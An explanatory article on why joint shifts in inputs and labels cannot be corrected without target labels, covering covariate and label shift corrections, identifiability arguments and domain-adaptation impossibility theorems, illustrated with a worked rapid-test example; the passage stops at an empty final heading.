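# Why a shift in both inputs and labels is hard to correct without target labels

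## What changes when inputs and labels both shift?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "ill" or "healthy" to a set of measurements, or "spam" or "legitimate" to an email. People usually fit the rule to correctly labeled examples, and textbook theory assumes that later examples will come from the same probability distribution. In practice, the distribution often changes. A second hospital has older patients than the first, spammers change their wording, or an epidemic raises the share of coughs caused by pneumonia. Dataset shift is a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between training and use.

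A shift is hardest to correct when the new conditions supply inputs but no labels, because labels cost money or arrive late. Unsupervised domain adaptation means fitting a classifier for the new conditions using old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs. Whether this can work depends on what has changed. Two special kinds of change have well-understood corrections, but each correction relies on one part of the distribution staying the same, and in the general case no part does.

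### Source, target and the two factorisations

Let x be the input and y the label. The labelled training data come from the source distribution, P, and the classifier will run on data from the target distribution, Q. Lowercase p and q are the corresponding probabilities or densities. Target labels are the true labels of examples from Q, and none are available in this setting. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, illustrate the setting with two hospitals. The data from Budapest include each patient's age, cholesterol level and heart-disease label, while the data from Long Beach, California, include only age and cholesterol. The Long Beach patients also differ in age from those in Budapest, so a line that separates patients with and without heart disease in Budapest separates them poorly in Long Beach.

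The risk of a classifier h is its average loss over a distribution. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The goal is low risk on Q, but the available labels allow risk to be measured directly only on P.

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The first product multiplies how often each input occurs by the probability of each label given that input. The second multiplies how common each class is by the distribution of inputs within that class. The choice between them is a matter of convenience until the joint distribution changes. Each factorisation then suggests a different factor that might have changed alone.

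Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input). The usual reference for the term is Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Amos Storkey calls this prior probability shift in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection of much of the early work edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Others call it target shift, where "target" means the label, not the distribution Q.

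Despite its name, label shift also changes the distribution of inputs, p(x). If ill people test positive more often than healthy people, and more people fall ill, then more tests come back positive. The relation p(y|x) changes as well. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough: in an epidemic, a coughing patient is more likely to have pneumonia, even though pneumonia causes coughs exactly as it did before. Covariate shift can also change the distribution of labels, p(y). If the inputs associated with illness become more common, the share of ill people usually rises.

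The inputs and the labels can both change under covariate shift, label shift or more general shifts, so telling these cases apart requires looking at the conditional probabilities. Where every combination of input and label can occur, p(y|x) and p(x|y) together determine the joint distribution, so any shift must change at least one of them. Covariate shift changes p(x|y) and leaves p(y|x) fixed, while label shift does the reverse. Joint shift, or general dataset shift, allows both to change, and it is a distinct problem exactly when both do.

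### A rapid test in two populations

A small example shows the arithmetic of both corrections. Let x be the result of a rapid test and y the presence of a disease. In the source population, half of the people test positive, and the disease is present in 80% of those who test positive and 20% of those who test negative. So half of the source population is ill, and the test is positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. The two pairs of percentages match only because of the numbers chosen here.

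In the target, 70% of people test positive, but nobody has a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose a doctor treats anyone who is more likely ill than not. In the source, that means treating people who test positive and sending the others home. The doctor must now decide whom to treat in the target, and in particular whether to treat people who test negative.

### Correcting covariate shift by weighting

The standard correction starts from an identity. With ℓ(h(x), y) for the loss when the classifier outputs h(x) and the truth is y, and with sums over all inputs and labels, the target risk is

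R(h) = Σ ℓ(h(x), y) q(x, y) = Σ ℓ(h(x), y) · q(x, y)/p(x, y) · p(x, y)

The last expression is an average over the source in which each example carries an importance weight, the ratio of its target probability to its source probability. Kouw and Loog note that this relates the source to the target risk only "superficially", and indeed the ratio still contains q(x, y), which nobody can estimate without target labels. The assumption of covariate shift removes the obstacle. If p(y|x) is the same in both distributions, it cancels from the ratio and leaves

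w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

The weight w(x) depends only on the input. The practitioner multiplies each source example's loss by w(x) and looks for the classifier with the smallest weighted total, so that inputs common in the target count for more.

Samples from both p(x) and q(x) are available, but estimating two densities in many dimensions and then dividing them is unreliable. The lecture notes for MIT's *6.7900 Fall 2024* (2024), a machine-learning course, instead describe training a second classifier on an equal mix of source and target inputs to predict which distribution each input came from. If s(x) is the predicted probability of "target", an ideal classifier has s(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so s(x)/(1 − s(x)) equals the weight q(x)/p(x). If the pools are unequal, this ratio must also be multiplied by the number of source inputs divided by the number of target inputs.

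For the rapid test, we can calculate the weights directly. They are 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for a positive result and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for a negative one. The weighted proportion of ill people in the source is 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.62, so 62% of the target population is ill. The risk of illness after a negative test stays at 20%, so the doctor still sends those patients home.

The decisions did not move because the best prediction for a given input depends only on p(y|x), which covariate shift leaves unchanged. A model that captures p(y|x) correctly therefore needs no weights, a point Storkey emphasizes. He accepts that weighting can help a model too simple to express the truth, such as a straight line through points on a curve. With weights, the line fits the part of the curve where the target inputs lie and ignores the rest. But he regards this as a saving in computation, not a fundamental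 gain in modelling. Kanamori and Shimodaira, in a later chapter of the same volume, start from the too-simple model. They show that ordinary maximum likelihood is then heavily biased under covariate shift, that weighting removes the bias as the sample grows, and that in small samples the weighted estimate tends to vary more than the unweighted one. The two chapters disagree less than they seem to, because their difference lies in how often one expects the model class to contain the true p(y|x).

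Weighting also needs overlap, meaning that anything that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. Where q(x) is positive and p(x) is zero, the ratio is undefined and there are no source labels to learn from. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, points out that overlap can hold formally while some target events are so rare in the source that they look impossible in practice. A handful of source examples then carries most of the weight, so the estimate varies widely depending on which examples were sampled.

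### Correcting label shift by solving for the class proportions

Under label shift the factor that cancels is p(x|y), and the importance weight becomes w(y) = q(y)/p(y). If someone knew the new class proportions, a short calculation would finish the job. Bayes' rule gives p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x)/p(y) in the source and the matching expression in the target. Setting the two equal and making the probabilities sum to one yields

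q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σ w(y′) p(y′|x)

where the sum runs over all classes y′. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), call this a well-known formula. Its attraction is that nobody has to refit the classifier. One multiplies its output for each class by w(y) and rescales.

The hard part is estimating q(y), the distribution of target labels. Correcting covariate shift requires a ratio of two distributions with samples from both, but here the numerator is q(y), and no target labels have been observed. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, consider this the most challenging step. q(y) has to be inferred from the target inputs, using the unchanged p(x|y).

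One route goes through the confusion matrix, the table of how often a classifier gives each output for each true class. Take any fixed classifier f and write ŷ for its output. The output depends on the label only through x, and p(x|y) has not changed, so the classifier's pattern of errors within each class has not changed either. For every possible output i,

q(ŷ = i) = Σ p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j)

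with the sum over the classes j. The left-hand side is the share of target inputs that receive output i, which one can count. The p terms come from labelled source data that played no part in training f. With k classes this makes k linear equations in k unknown proportions.

In the example the test result itself can serve as the classifier. If π is the share of ill people in the target, then

0.7 = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π)

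and π = 0.5/0.6, or 83.3%. The weights are 0.833/0.5 = 1.667 for the ill and 0.167/0.5 = 0.333 for the healthy. After a negative test, the source probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.333 and 0.267 before rescaling, so the risk of illness is 0.333/0.6, or 55.6%. The doctor should now treat these patients.

Saerens and colleagues described the confusion-matrix method as the standard procedure in 2002, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge a 1966 precursor in epidemiology. Their paper added proofs that the estimate converges to the true value, bounds on its error, and evidence that the method works on modern, high-dimensional inputs. The method can use a biased or inaccurate classifier because the matrix measures the classifier's errors and the equations account for them.

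The method requires that the shift be label shift, that every class in the target also occur in the source, and that the confusion matrix be invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible as long as the classifier gives a positive output at different rates for each class. If a test came back positive equally often for the ill and the healthy, π would drop out of the equation above. A weak classifier can make the estimates less accurate even when the matrix is invertible. Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of the estimated weights by a quantity that grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of joint probabilities p(ŷ, y). The rapid test has a σ of 0.3. A test that is right for only 60% of each group would have a σ of 0.1, making the bound nine times as large for the same samples and the same shift.

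Saerens and colleagues instead proposed using expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for maximum-likelihood estimation when some variables are hidden. Their method starts with the source proportions as its guess for q(y). It applies the correction formula to every target input, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new guess, and repeats until the guess settles. Each round increases the likelihood of the target inputs or leaves it unchanged. On the rapid test, the estimate starts at 50%, rises to 62%, 69.4% and 73.9% over the first three rounds, and eventually settles at 83.3%.

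EM's first estimate, 62% ill, is the covariate-shift answer, because the first round applies the unadjusted source risks to the target inputs, which is all that covariate shift requires. EM then revises this estimate because, if the test behaves as before, a population that is 62% ill would produce only 57.2% positives, fewer than were observed.

In the original experiments, Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on artificial data with two equally common classes and applied them to test sets with other proportions. When the true share of the first class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method estimated 18.1%. Correcting with EM raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true proportions. On three medical datasets, the gain ranged from 0.7 percentage points for breast cancer to 8.9 for diabetes. In all of these tests, the researchers created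 the shift by choosing how many cases of each class to include. Label shift held by construction, so the results show how well the method estimates proportions when its assumption is true, but not how often it is true.

Unlike the confusion-matrix method, EM also requires the classifier's outputs to be accurate probabilities, and neural networks are often overconfident. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that the EM estimate converges to the true proportions if the classifier is calibrated (among inputs with a stated probability of 80%, 80% really belong to the class) and the distributions of its outputs within the classes are linearly independent. For a calibrated classifier, the second condition is equivalent to the invertibility of the confusion matrix computed from the stated probabilities. In the rapid-test example, suppose that a miscalibrated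 classifier reports a 90% risk after a positive test and 10% after a negative one, when the source frequencies are 80% and 20%. EM then estimates that 75% are ill instead of 83.3%, while the confusion-matrix estimate stays at 83.3% because it uses only the counts.

With good calibration the advantage reverses. In the experiments of Garg and colleagues, EM's mean squared error was between two and ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift. They attribute the difference to information that the confusion matrix throws away: in its usual form, an input with a stated probability of 51% counts the same as one with 99%. (Anyone who reads these papers side by side should know that the subscript t marks the training data in Saerens and colleagues and the target in Garg and colleagues.)

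### Two answers from the same data

The two corrections start from the same source data and the same 70%, and they disagree about almost everything else.

| Share of people | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing positive | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Ill overall | 50% | 62% | 83.3% |
| Ill, among positive tests | 80% | 80% | 95.2% |
| Ill, among negative tests | 20% | 20% | 55.6% |
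| Testing positive, among the ill | 80% | 90.3% | 80% |
| Testing positive, among the healthy | 20% | 36.8% | 20% |

Covariate shift holds the third and fourth rows fixed and lets the last two change, while label shift does the opposite. The available data fit both columns equally well, since both reproduce the source exactly and both give 70% positive tests in the target.

Assuming the wrong kind of shift can lead to worse treatment decisions. If a missed case and a needless treatment count equally, treating only patients who test positive gives an error rate of 20% in both columns. A doctor who assumes label shift would instead treat everyone, which lowers the error rate to 16.7% if that assumption is right but raises it to 38% if the shift is a covariate shift.

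The usual advice is to assume covariate shift when the inputs cause the labels and label shift when the labels cause the inputs. In Storkey's example of covariate shift, a model predicts lung cancer from smoking habits, and a smoking ban changes the habits in the population but not the risk that goes with a given habit. Diseases cause symptoms and test results, which suggests label shift. For the rapid test, label shift is a reasonable assumption if the extra positives come from an outbreak, but not if the target is a clinic to which other doctors refer people because they tested positive. The disease still causes the test result in that clinic, but patients are selected on x, and selection on x alone preserves p(y|x), as covariate shift requires. Choosing between the two assumptions therefore requires knowing how the sample was selected as well as which variable causes the other.

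Both changes can also happen together, or the test itself can change. Suppose an outbreak brings a new strain that the test detects less often. More people are ill, a smaller fraction of ill people test positive, and the risk of illness after each result generally changes too. Because both conditional distributions have changed, neither correction is justified.

Tasche uses "dataset shift" in the broad sense that Moreno-Torres and colleagues gave it in 2012, under which any difference between the two joint distributions qualifies. Because such differences can have very different causes, he considers a catch-all treatment "difficult if not impossible", and he describes the named types of shift as a workaround that makes tailored methods possible. His general version of the correction formula shows where the difficulty lies. Write r(x, y) = q(x|y)/p(x|y) for the change in the inputs within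 class y. Then, given overlap,

q(y|x) = r(x, y) w(y) p(y|x) / Σ r(x, y′) w(y′) p(y′|x)

Under label shift, every r equals 1, which recovers the formula of Saerens and colleagues. Under covariate shift, the product r(x, y) w(y) is the same for every class, so it cancels and leaves p(y|x). Without either assumption, the class proportions and a function r for each class are all unknown, and the target data provide only the distribution of x.

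In the rapid test example, the target population has three unknowns: the share of people who are ill, the rate of positive tests among the ill, and the rate of positive tests among the healthy. We observe only one number, the 70%. Under covariate shift, we can also take the risk of illness for each test result from the source. Under label shift, we can instead take the two rates of positive tests. Under a joint shift, we can take neither pair, so many populations would produce the same data, and the table's two target columns show only two of them.

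## Why do unlabelled target inputs not reveal the new labels?

In the rapid-test example, the target data supply one equation for three unknown numbers. Testing more people would make the 70% more precise but would not add a second equation. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. With infinitely large samples, the practitioner would know p(x, y) and q(x) exactly and lack only q(y|x).

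### Counting the free numbers

Suppose the input takes m different values and there are k classes. The target distribution is then a table of mk probabilities that sum to one, which leaves mk − 1 free numbers. The unlabelled inputs give the total for each of the m input values. These totals also sum to one, so they fix m − 1 numbers. The rest stay open:

(mk − 1) − (m − 1) = m(k − 1)

Unlabelled target inputs leave k − 1 label probabilities undetermined for each of the m input values, which is the whole of q(y|x). Richer inputs do not help, because each additional input value adds k unknown entries to the target table and only one known total. The source table is fully known, but it describes P and does not constrain Q unless we assume a relation between the two. Tasche (2026) states in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* that meaningful prediction of the target labels, or even of their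 distribution, is not feasible without such an assumption.

For the rapid test, m and k are both 2, so two numbers stay free: the risk of illness after a positive test, a, and after a negative test, b. The doctor's source rule is to treat only people who test positive. Its accuracy in the target is

0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

The accuracy is 100% if everyone who tests positive is ill and everyone who tests negative is healthy, and 0% if the reverse is true. Both cases are consistent with 70% of tests being positive, as is every accuracy in between. Overlap rules out none of these accuracies, because all four combinations of test result and illness occur in the source.

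Even if a health ministry announced that the true share of ill people was still 50%, one number would remain unknown, and the accuracy of the doctor's rule could be anything from 20% to 80%. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models*, call this case, in which p(y) stays the same and p(x|y) changes, "in general ill-posed".

The covariate-shift and label-shift corrections both put the accuracy of the doctor's rule at 80%, although they disagree about whom to treat. So knowing one classifier's accuracy is not enough to determine the labels, but knowing every classifier's accuracy would be. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identified if and only if q(y|x) is. The proof takes two candidates for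 q(y|x) that fit the same inputs and constructs a classifier whose error differs between them. This classifier outputs "healthy" wherever the first candidate gives the higher risk of illness and "ill" wherever the second does, so its error is higher under the first. In the rapid test, label shift implies a higher risk than covariate shift after either result, so the classifier calls everyone healthy. Its error is 83.3% under label shift and 62% under covariate shift.

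Garg and colleagues also give an example with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, in which the same observable data fit both kinds of shift. They claim that every classifier then has a different error under each shift. This is slightly too strong, because the last step of the proof has a sign error, and the two errors can be equal. This happens, for instance, if the source classes are equally common and the classifier's cutoff is midway between the curves. The impossibility result still holds, since it requires only one classifier whose errors differ.

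### Two targets with opposite labels

The free numbers would matter less if some method did reasonably well whatever their values. With two classes, a short proof rules this out. Call the labels 0 and 1, take any distribution of target inputs, and choose any rule g that gives each input a label. In target A, the true label is always g(x). In target B, it is always the opposite, 1 − g(x). At every input, a classifier h agrees with exactly one of the two, so

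error of h on A + error of h on B = 1

The labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs have the same distribution whether the target is A or B, so an adaptation method produces the same classifier in both cases (or the same mix of classifiers, if it uses random numbers). Its expected errors on A and B therefore sum to 1, so no method can guarantee an error below 1/2, which the doctor would get by tossing a coin for each patient. With k classes, the same proof uses k targets whose labels are rotated by one class each time. At each input, a classifier is right for exactly one of these targets, so its worst error is at least 1 − 1/k, the error of random guessing.

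The argument also holds when the labels are uncertain. If one target has risk r(x) at each input and another has 1 − r(x), the errors on the two targets still sum to 1. Reversing the source risks of 80% and 20% raises the doctor's error from 20% to 80%. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight and the same pictures kept arriving, nobody could tell that anything had changed without seeing labels.

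The proof concerns guarantees and does not imply that adaptation fails on every real shift. A practitioner may have good reasons to dismiss target B, since nobody expects cats and dogs to swap names. But those reasons have to come from outside the data, even when the alternatives are few and plausible. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which a learner has to decide whether to classify points by their horizontal or their vertical coordinate. No amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can settle this, because the two possible targets differ only in their labels. Kouw and Loog conclude more generally that every adaptive classifier has a problem setting in which it fails, because each relies on some condition that one has to assume.

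### Shifts that leave the inputs unchanged

People who run a classifier often monitor its inputs and take an alarm as a sign that the model needs attention. But p(x) can stay exactly the same while p(y|x) changes. Suppose the outbreak of the new strain raises the share of ill people from 50% to 70%, and the test is positive for only 62.9% of the ill. It is still positive for 20% of the healthy. The share of positive tests is then

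0.7 × 0.629 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.5

which is the source value. The risk of illness has risen from 80% to 88% after a positive test and from 20% to 52% after a negative one. The doctor's rule now has an error rate of 32% instead of 20%, and treating everyone would be slightly better, at 30%. Someone who compares test results before and after the outbreak finds no difference, however many people take the test.

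Both standard corrections also change nothing. The covariate-shift weights are all 1 because the inputs have not changed, and the label-shift equation still gives 50% ill. Their agreement is not evidence that the labels are unchanged, because both corrections assume that this kind of shift does not occur.

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) uses the same situation to show that a joint shift cannot be identified without target labels. If the inputs have the same distribution in source and target, a method that uses only the inputs should estimate no change in performance. The true change can be arbitrarily bad, because the distribution of labels given each input can change in any way.

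The outbreak example depends on two changes cancelling exactly, which is unlikely. But labels can also change meaning while the inputs stay the same, and this requires no coincidence. Dive into Deep Learning gives as examples diagnostic criteria for mental illness, job titles and the names Americans use for soft drinks, which vary by region. When a committee revises a diagnostic manual, a patient may gain or lose a diagnosis without any change in symptoms.

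### When the inputs carry some information

Knowing how the data arise can make the inputs more useful. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argue that the value of unlabelled inputs depends on whether a classifier predicts an effect from its cause or a cause from its effect. In their model, a cause has some distribution, and a mechanism, p(effect|cause), turns the cause into the effect in the same way whatever that distribution is. They assume that the distribution and the mechanism are independent, in that neither contains information about the other and a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other.

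If X causes Y, then p(x) is the distribution of the cause and p(y|x) is the mechanism. By assumption, p(x) carries no information about p(y|x), so more unlabelled inputs cannot improve an estimate of p(y|x). Schölkopf and colleagues also conclude that when p(x) changes, we should assume p(y|x) has stayed the same, as in covariate shift. This is a sensible default, but the independence of p(x) and p(y|x) also means that we could not detect a change in the mechanism from the inputs alone.

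If Y causes X, the independent parts are p(y) and p(x|y). Both p(x) and p(y|x) depend on these parts, so p(x) can carry information about p(y|x). For example, someone who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7. If images of the same digit resemble one another, they form clusters in p(x), and the gaps between the clusters suggest where the label changes. Under label shift with an invertible confusion matrix, unlabelled target inputs and labelled source data together are enough to determine the target p(y|x).

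In general, the inputs determine much less. Swapping the labels of two clusters leaves p(x) unchanged, so the proof with opposite labels applies here too. The rapid test also involves predicting a cause from its effect, yet its target inputs leave two numbers undetermined. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) states only that p(x) "may" share information with p(y|x) when Y causes X.

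Schölkopf and colleagues state that they prove no theorems, but Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning*, prove some about how much a predictor's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. When X causes Y, unlabelled target inputs do not reduce this excess. With labelled source data, it shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples, but only if p(y|x) is the same in source and target. When Y causes X, the excess typically shrinks in proportion to one over the number of unlabelled target inputs, and it can do so even when the source and target mechanisms differ.

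This second result avoids the counting argument only under strong assumptions. Wu and colleagues take the causal direction as given and assume that every distribution belongs to a known family with a few unknown parameters. They also need regularity conditions under which the target inputs determine those parameters. The rapid test cannot meet such conditions if its three numbers are all free to vary. Two classes from the same family cannot meet them either, unless something else indicates which class is which.

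The empirical support comes from semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled and many unlabelled examples from a single distribution. Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed three published comparisons after sorting the datasets by causal direction. In the regression data, unlabelled inputs reduced the error on all seven datasets in which the predicted variable caused some of the inputs (p = 0.0156, the lowest possible value for their two-sided test with seven datasets). There was usually little improvement on the nine datasets with the opposite direction (p = 0.65), but nine datasets are too few to show that the benefit is zero. The classification results showed the same pattern, but the inputs caused the label in only one dataset in one comparison and three in the other, and the researchers describe their sorting of these datasets as subjective. Since source and target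 were the same in all three comparisons, the results also provide little evidence about how much unlabelled inputs help after a shift.

The causal argument also assumes that no hidden factor influences both X and Y, and it can fail when the sample depends on the effect, as in the clinic that receives people because they tested positive. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with patients who go to different clinics depending on how severe their symptoms are. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) points out that covariate shift is itself an untestable assumption with causal content, so assuming it does not avoid causal claims.

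### What a limit on the change buys

An assumption need not fix q(y|x) completely to be useful. Suppose someone is willing to say that the probability of each label, at every input, differs between source and target by at most d. Write q(h(x)|x) for the target probability that the classifier's label for x is correct. The classifier's accuracy is the average of this quantity over the target inputs, and the covariate-shift estimate is the same average with p(h(x)|x) in its place. The difference between them is

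Σ q(x) [q(h(x)|x) − p(h(x)|x)]

Each bracket lies between −d and d, and the q(x) values sum to one, so the target accuracy lies within d of the covariate-shift estimate. The estimate requires that the target inputs also occur in the source. If 5% of them never do, the classifier could be right on all of that 5% or none of it.

For the rapid test, the estimate is 80%. The table shows what follows from different limits.

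| Largest change in risk (d) | Accuracy of treating only positives | Share of people ill | Is treating only positives sure to be the best rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (covariate shift) | 80% | 62% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 70% to 90% | 52% to 72% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 60% to 100% | 42% to 82% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 40% to 100% | 28% to 88% | No |
| 0.8 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | No |

The last column shows that a decision can be safe even when the accuracy is uncertain. The source risks of 80% and 20% are both 30 percentage points from 50%. As long as d is below 0.3, the risk after a positive test stays above 50% and the risk after a negative test stays below it, so the doctor can decide without knowing the exact values. In the label-shift version of the example, the risk after a negative test rises by 35.6 points, so the doctor would need a reason to rule out that version before assuming that d is below 0.3.

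More unlabelled data cannot narrow these ranges, because larger samples remove only the uncertainty about q(x), not the uncertainty about the labels, which depends on d. d cannot be determined from the target inputs either. Every pair of risks behind the table, from the source values to their complete reversal, is compatible with 70% positive tests. Given overlap, d = 0 always fits the data, because one can combine the observed q(x) with the source's p(y|x). With two classes, a complete reversal fits equally well. An estimate of d from these data alone would therefore reflect the estimator's assumptions.

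A value for d can come from labels collected elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mainly consider problems with at least two labelled sources, and treat the range of possible changes as something to be learned from these sources. They assume that every domain's distribution, including the new one's, comes from a common "mother" distribution. If the risk after a negative test varied by only five points across ten earlier clinics, that would be a reason to expect a small change in the eleventh, unless something sets that clinic apart.

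Knowing how the change happens can also put a limit on d. Dive into Deep Learning notes that changes in what labels mean are often gradual, in time or across a region. If the doctor could be confident that neither risk moves by more than two percentage points a month, d would be at most 0.02 times the number of months since the last confirmed diagnoses. Treating only positives would then be safe for just under 15 months. But a new strain could make it unsafe within a week, and the test results might not show the change.

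## Can a better algorithm get around the missing labels?

The rapid test has only two possible results, and the counting argument allowed any target labels. In practice, most learners choose from a restricted class of classifiers, such as straight lines, and people tend to use them on targets whose inputs resemble the source inputs. A better algorithm might be able to exploit these restrictions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked which restrictions would make it possible for an algorithm to succeed.

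### What counts as success

In their model, a learner is any procedure that takes m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs and returns a classifier with two possible outputs, 0 and 1. The standard of comparison is a class of classifiers, H, chosen in advance. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random samples, its target error is at most ε above the lowest target error in H. Its classifier does not have to come from H. (Ben-David and colleagues write Q for the source and P for the target, the reverse of the notation here.)

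A condition suffices for adaptation if a single learner succeeds on every source-target pair that meets it, with sample sizes that depend only on ε and δ, because nobody knows the two distributions in advance. Ben-David and colleagues examine three conditions: covariate shift, similar input distributions, and a classifier in H that does well on both source and target. The last two come from an earlier error bound.

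### Source error, distance and joint error

To measure similarity, take any two classifiers in H and look at the inputs on which they disagree. This set of inputs has some probability in the source and some probability in the target. The distance D is twice the largest difference between these probabilities, over all pairs of classifiers in H:

D = 2 max |Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′)|

D depends on the class of classifiers H as well as on the data. Two input distributions can look very different and still have a distance of zero if every pair of classifiers in H disagrees equally often on both.

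The joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. Call that classifier h*. For any other classifier h in H,

target error of h ≤ target error of h* + Q(h ≠ h*)

because wherever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. By the definition of D, Q(h ≠ h*) is at most P(h ≠ h*) + D/2. Finally, wherever h and h* disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong, so P(h ≠ h*) is at most the sum of their source errors. Putting these together gives

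target error of h ≤ source error of h + D/2 + λ

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published a bound of this kind in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) and developed it further in 2010. Some versions define the distance without the factor of 2 and add the whole distance to the bound.

The derivation does not assume covariate shift, so the bound also holds under joint shift. If D and λ are both small, a learner can ignore the target inputs, fit a classifier to the source and still do well on the target. Ben-David (2012), in the slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, notes that guarantees for such learners can be read as showing when domain adaptation is not needed.

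Labelled source data are enough to estimate the source error, and unlabelled inputs from both distributions are enough to estimate D. The required sample size depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. But λ includes a target error, so nobody can compute it without target labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of term as the prior hardness of the problem and notes that measuring it usually takes some target labels. Of the 24 entries in the survey's summary of learning bounds, 16 contain a term that cannot be estimated from the available data.

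For the rapid test, let H contain all four rules: treat everyone, no one, only the positives or only the negatives. The share of positive tests rises from 50% to 70%, so D/2 is 0.2. The doctor's rule of treating only positives has a source error of 0.2, so its target error is at most 0.4 + λ. Under both covariate shift and label shift, λ is 0.4 and the bound is 0.8, although the rule's true target error is 0.2 in both cases. If the risks of illness are reversed, λ is 0.88 and the bound is useless because it exceeds 1. Across all targets that fit the data, λ ranges from 0.2 to 1.

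A large λ means that no classifier in H does well on both distributions. The target may still be easy to classify, since H may contain a classifier that does very well on the target but badly on the source. The learner then has difficulty finding that classifier because the source labels are evidence against it.

### One dataset, two opposite targets

The bound applies to learners that ignore the target inputs, so a learner that uses them might do better. Importance weighting uses them, so Ben-David and colleagues tested it on two constructed problems (their Examples 7 and 8). The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and H consists of thresholds, which assign label 1 to inputs below a cutoff and label 0 to the rest.

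The source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 everywhere else. The target inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. In Example 7 their label is always 1, as it is for source inputs in that range. In Example 8 it is always 0. (The original examples leave the width of the target range open, and it is 0.1 here.)

A learner that ignores the target inputs picks the threshold classifier with the lowest source error. That classifier has a cutoff of 0.7, and its source error is 10% because it mislabels the source inputs above 0.9. It labels every target input 0, so its target error is 100% in Example 7 and 0% in Example 8.

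A reweighting learner gives each source example above 0.9 a weight of 10 and every other example a weight of 0. The examples with nonzero weight are all labelled 1, so the learner moves the cutoff to 1 and labels every target input 1. Its target error is 0% in Example 7 and 100% in Example 8.

| | Example 7 | Example 8 |
|---|---|---|
| True label of the target inputs | 1 | 0 |
| Target error without weights | 100% | 0% |
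| Target error with weights | 0% | 100% |
| D/2 without weights | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D/2 with weights | 0 | 0 |
| λ without weights | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| λ with weights | 0 | 1 |

The source data and the target inputs are the same in both examples, so no learner can distinguish them without target labels, although a single target label would be enough. Overlap holds in both, since source inputs occur everywhere in the target range. Label shift cannot explain the target inputs, because any mixture of the two source classes would include inputs below 0.9. Only Example 7 satisfies covariate shift. In Example 8, the label of inputs above 0.9 has changed and so has the distribution of inputs within each class, which makes it a joint shift in the strict sense.

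The last four rows of the table show how weighting changes the error bound. Ben-David and colleagues point out that making the source inputs look like the target inputs may not reduce the bound. Weighting brings the distance down to zero, but λ must then be computed for the weighted source. In Example 8, every classifier's errors on the weighted source and on the target sum to 1, so λ rises to 1. A practitioner would see the distance fall in both examples but would not see this rise in λ. Training methods that try to make source and target features look alike face the same risk.

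Before weighting, λ is small in both examples. The sum of errors is 0.2 in Example 7 with a cutoff of 1, and 0.1 in Example 8 with a cutoff of 0.7. So even a reliable guarantee that some threshold does well on both distributions would not help the learner choose between the two examples.

Later measures of how source and target are related have not removed the need for target labels. *A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) traces many of them to one quantity, the worst target performance among classifiers in H that do nearly as well as possible on the source. This quantity describes the value of source data better than a symmetric distance does, because transfer may work in one direction and fail in the other. In the threshold problems, only the classifier with its cutoff at 0.7 has the lowest source error, so the worst target error is 100% in Example 7 and 0% in Example 8.

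### Close inputs with different labels

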